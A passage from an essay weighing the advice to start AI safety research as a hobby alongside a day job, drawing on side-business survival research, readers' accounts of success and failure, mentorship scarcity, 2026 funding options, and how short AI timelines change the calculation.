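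Raffiee and Feng used a long-running survey of Americans who were 14 to 22 years old in 1979, and looked at 2,198 periods of full-time self-employment among 1,093 of them between 1994 and 2008. Some had gone straight from a job to full-time self-employment, and others had first run the business alongside a job. Management-Issues' *Slow burn beats big bang* quotes the main result, that the "hazard of exit" was 33.3% lower for people who started on the side. At any given time, those of them still in business were a third less likely to stop than people who had gone straight to full-time self-employment. Raffiee and Feng counted only the time after people left their day jobs, so the years spent running a business on the side don't inflate the result.

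They explain that a side business works like an option, letting the owner learn at little cost whether the idea is any good before deciding whether to commit. The advantage was larger for people who had started businesses before, which fits Byrnes's case quite well, as AGI safety was his fifth long hobby.

Raffiee and Feng tested for hidden traits that people who started on the side might share, and found no sign of them. But the comparison includes only the side businesses that seemed promising enough for their owners to quit a job. It supports waiting before quitting, but it doesn't show how many side businesses reach that point. It also measures survival, and a business can survive for years without doing anything important. Owners can use sales to decide whether to go full-time, while alignment researchers must rely on their own judgement, readers' comments and whether anyone offers a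 grant.

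## For whom does the advice work?

Few commenters on *Changing the world through slack & hobbies* thought Byrnes was simply wrong. Most who disagreed described circumstances in which doing important work as a hobby would go badly, and one had just had that experience.

### Energy left after work

This reader, a software engineer, decided in December 2021 to move into alignment. He set himself the modest goal of extending a published paper and writing a short article about it for LessWrong, and he talked regularly with an alignment researcher. But his job was writing database code for a startup, he didn't enjoy programming, and he had little time and even less energy for the paper. He finished nothing, and estimated that another year at that rate would produce almost no value. So he negotiated a raise, kept his expenses low and saved until he could afford to quit and try research full-time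 without funding.

Byrnes still advises other people to try the work as a hobby first. If that fails, he says, they shouldn't conclude that they would be bad at it as a job. They can save up for some free time instead. He suggests at least three months, thinks six should be enough and sees little point in more than twelve.

Byrnes recommends a pleasant job that the person is really good at. The engineer didn't have one, so his failure isn't quite a test of the advice. But he also said he couldn't easily find another job with decent pay and work-life balance. chillphysicsenjoyer, the part-time biophysicist, worked for big companies for several years before being able to leave reliably at about five. The first step of Byrnes's plan alone can therefore take years, and a new graduate may have to start with a tiring job.

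Another commenter, who managed what the engineer couldn't, chose to work full-time in software and do "academic-like stuff on the side", including a fair amount on AI safety, though they left open whether it amounted to much. Since two people in the same occupation had such different experiences, people will probably learn more about whether the advice works for them from a few months of trying it than from their job title.

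On the EA Forum, a reader of Byrnes's essay worried that people in the movement would ruin their health by trying to be productive all the time, and said it was important to have hobbies that will never be useful. Byrnes's plan does use up hours that people normally spend recovering from work. He already had a history of four ambitious hobbies and seems to enjoy them, so the work may have been recreation for him, but it is a second job for someone who has to force themselves to start each evening.

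### Knowing enough to choose a project

One LessWrong reader doubted that beginners can choose good projects. The reader wrote that a person needs some fluency in a topic to plan research that will predictably lead to clear results. That means having a mentor who picks the projects and adjusts them along the way, unusual luck, unusual talent, or at least a few years of study.

Mentors are hard to get. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, have grown about twentyfold in three years, and that getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Most beginners without a mentor will have to rely on study. A day job can pay for that study but also slows it down.

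Richard Möhn tried to do without the years of study. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), he describes four years of trying to become an alignment researcher with a bachelor's degree in computer science, some of them alongside part-time work. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano paid for nine months of his work between January 2019 and January 2020. After that, two funds rejected his applications and he gave up. In a note added two weeks later, he wrote that his biggest strategic mistake was probably aiming for results and a job from the start, instead of spending 2016 to 2018 learning the basics of machine learning.

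Möhn's regret supports Byrnes's advice to study first and get money later, but it also shows that there may be a lot to study. Byrnes already had 15 years of physics behind him, which must have helped when he taught himself neuroscience. Möhn also regretted moving between research areas, because he had to start from scratch each time. Changing areas is probably harder for a beginner than it was for Byrnes.

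chillphysicsenjoyer looked for a supervisor instead. They had a master's degree and one paper, which they call "trash", and they emailed a new researcher every couple of weeks for about two years. The first person to reply seriously took them on. They suspect that part-timers take up a lot of a group's time, and that a finance job on their CV made them look uncommitted. Their guess that 20% of the hours can bring 30% to 90% of the effect applies to someone who already has a supervisor, so it leaves out those two years. A commenter with a similar hobby in quantum physics, pursued alongside a technical writing job and without any such arrangement, found it fun but called their own output "not impressive".

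### How much slack, and when

One reader thought Byrnes overstated the importance of slack. This reader's impression was that the people who accomplish the most have usually had small to moderate amounts of slack and been good at choosing neglected questions, which can look from the outside like having lots of time. This fits the reader's view that the hobby is a normal way into direct work. If the reader is right, someone who already has a few free evenings should put more effort into choosing a question than into finding an easier job.

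In a similar disagreement under the LessWrong essay *On slack having room to be excited*, a commenter doubted that most lives lack slack, given how many hours people spend on television and the internet. The author thought this was fair and had since heard from a few people who felt they had too much slack. But hours of television are weak evidence, because people also watch it when they are too tired to do anything else.

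Another reader replied to Byrnes with a passage from the essay *Quit Your Job*. The passage argues that the best way to search for solutions to complex problems is to follow interesting novelties, and that nobody can do this properly in a structured nine-to-five environment. The reader seems to have posted it in support of Byrnes. It supports his case for exploring but argues against keeping the day job.

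Slack also changes with age. One commenter found independent work hard when the demands of children and career were at their peak, and got more time for it by retiring early. For the busy years, this person recommended writing down ideas, reading or listening while commuting, and trying to keep the job from taking up all of one's thinking. Byrnes managed to start on AGI safety while he had two young children.

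People who have some time but no project of their own could volunteer. David Denkenberger commented that dozens of volunteers had learned skills at his nonprofit, ALLFED, and that many had co-authored journal articles or joined the staff. They gave up some freedom to choose the question, but they got colleagues and a topic right away, which may suit the beginners in the previous section better than working alone. Byrnes had listed Denkenberger among people who turned their hobbies into proper jobs about as soon as possible, but Denkenberger said he was still volunteering for ALLFED and donating to it.

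### Curiosity or ambition

One reader compared doing important work as a hobby to founding an organisation, which people in EA value highly. The reader said that both require slack to turn a neglected idea into a concrete project. Anna Salamon, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, disagreed. She wrote that founders often try to make something big, whereas people who follow their interests in their leisure time don't worry at first about whether the work will lead to anything. She pointed to the "gentlemen scientists" who worked before governments funded science and achieved a lot for their numbers. She guessed that there were more easy discoveries to make then, but doubted that this was the only reason for their success.

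The reply to Salamon was that many of these gentlemen were intensely competitive. Joseph Montgolfier began building parachutes at about 35, years before the balloon, and thought about military uses as well as how to float a box to the ceiling with heat. Darwin sailed on the *Beagle* out of open-ended curiosity, but he was also ambitious and familiar with the big scientific and philosophical questions of his day. Neither hurried to build on his first idea. Each explored a broad theme until he found a connection to something his contemporaries cared about, and then worked hard on a specific project, which was a balloon for Montgolfier and a book for Darwin.

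Darwin is an odd model for Byrnes's readers, because he had family money and no day job. chillphysicsenjoyer's other example, Einstein, fits better, because he did some of his most important physics while working at a patent office. Salamon and the person who replied to her both describe a stage of exploring without a fixed goal, but they disagree about how much attention the explorer should pay to what matters to other people.

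Two of the failures described above suggest opposite answers to this question. The software engineer chose a paper he enjoyed, then realised that it wasn't centrally about AI safety, so even the work he did was of little use. Möhn chose machine learning because it seemed the most relevant to alignment. He later thought he might have done better in programming language theory, which already interested him. He wrote that he had spent four years doing "what I should do" and would now try what was fun. Byrnes had both the contact with the field's questions that the engineer needed and the interest in his own work that Möhn needed, since he followed whatever interested him but discussed it on a site full of people working on the same problem.

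### Getting a first grant in late 2026

The last step in Byrnes's plan is to apply for money. When he wrote the essay, an obvious place to try was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made over 820 grants after 2017, totalling just under $35 million. The fund's payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave an acceptance rate of 37.4% for the previous 16 months.

The LTFF closed in August 2026. Its former lead, Caleb Parikh, explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that its managers had other work they considered more valuable. Some of the grants that excited him most, including grants to individuals, had also caused legal difficulties for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. The managers decided to spend about $2.8 million of what was left on existing applications and similar projects, and to give about $0.9 million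 to a successor.

That successor, the Transformative AI Fund, accepts applications from individuals at any time, and its typical grant is $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. It started with about $1 million, enough for six grants at the top of that range or a hundred at the bottom. Its head, Lowe Lundin, hopes to raise much more. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, he warns that replies will be slow for the first few months. He also argues that the field has many ways of training people but too few organisations, so he is especially keen to help founders. A lone researcher may therefore be a less natural fit than someone planning a new group.

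The other main route for a newcomer is Lightcone Commons, a platform from the organisation that runs LessWrong, where one application goes to several funders. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, individuals in most countries can apply, and applicants describe what they are working on, what they would do with the money and who is involved, plus some practical details. The organisers have now decided the first round, in which they expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million, and they plan a new round about every three months.

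Smaller grants can come faster. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide from the summer of 2026, lists BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making fast grants to individuals and new projects that year, and Manifund, a platform where a grant can take only days. In Manifund's regranting programme, people with a budget make grants on their own judgement. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 such grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000, which would pay for a few months off work rather than a new career. The AI company Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Credits don't cover living expenses, so they suit hobbyists who already have a salary.

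Much more money exists, but strangers can't easily apply for it. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, expects to spend about $1 billion on AI in 2026. It usually finds grantees through its own research, and its staff closed an open call for proposals to make time for headhunting, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world work as AI safety grantmakers. FAR.AI, a research group, says on its *Grantmaking* page that it considers only people nominated by established experts.

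In 2020, Möhn thought he had failed partly because he didn't have good enough relationships with people who could have convinced the fund managers of his potential. He lived in southern Japan and rarely met other alignment researchers. A hobbyist in 2026 has more places to apply but may well have the same problem. Byrnes's suggestion to start with intelligent comments on other people's posts therefore seems shrewd, because commenting takes little effort and can make a hobbyist known to people who might later recommend them.

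The current chances of getting a grant are hard to estimate, and the Transformative AI Fund plans to publish its first figures by the end of the year. As a very loose guide, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that a general programme for small grants funded 42 of 654 applications, or 6%. Lightcone Commons puts the average wait for a charitable grant at over six months, and Lundin worries that applicants who can't get money in time will take a PhD place or a safe job. Hobbyists already have a safe job, so they can at least wait and apply again.

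None of this provides the paid free time that one EA Forum reader wanted. Lightcone's form and Lundin's announcement are both about projects, so people who haven't found their question will generally have to fund the search themselves. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, the safety researcher Braun (2026) complains that job and funding incentives are still "biased against research ambition", which is close to what Byrnes said about compromises. But the commenter Buck replied that the ambitious mood of one field, which tries to work out what happens inside neural networks, had probably made its research substantially worse. Ambition can do the same to a hobbyist's research, even without those incentives.

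Funding could also shrink suddenly. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the head of Coefficient Giving expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. Anthropic has since done so. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that several major safety funders have much of their wealth tied up in AI, and asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value. A day job is some protection against a loss of funding, though perhaps not for a programmer. Anthropic employees have told one of the people Chen consulted that an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy.

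### If transformative AI is close

Byrnes took about two years to get from his first posts to a grant. Someone who starts now at the same pace will get one around the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The group put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. If these forecasts are right, the hobbyist may get a grant only after the most important decisions have been made, or after AI can do the research better.

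A moderate belief in short timelines weakens the case for a hobby only a little, but a confident one removes most of it. In the earlier example with invented numbers, which covered five years and gave the hobby a one-in-four chance of becoming full-time after two, each hobby hour had to be worth about 3.9 times as much as an hour in the job. If there is an even chance that only the first two years count, the figure rises to about 4.6. If that is certain, it rises to 8, because the hobby never has time to become a job.

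The calculation generously assumes that the full-time job is available immediately. A doctorate usually takes longer than two years, so short timelines are an even bigger problem for the students Byrnes met who wanted to go to graduate school. Short timelines also undermine chillphysicsenjoyer's argument that people who get bored easily will accumulate more hours over a lifetime by doing a little each week, because the extra hours only help if the work is still useful decades later.

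The software engineer's alternative looks much better on a short schedule. Two years at five hours a week is 520 hours, or 13 weeks of full-time work, which is almost exactly his minimum of three months. A person with savings could do as much by next spring as an evening researcher would by the end of 2028, and would have whole days to think. They would probably still lose something, because changes of direction like Byrnes's may take months however many hours are available.

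The LessWrong curator suspects that pressure to act crowds out thought, and the engineer's story fits that suspicion. The engineer wrote that without the urgency he would have worked on education and ethics, which were among his strongest passions, and that he could often do no mental work at all on things that didn't interest him. He chose alignment because it seemed the most useful thing to do, but he couldn't work on it productively after his job.
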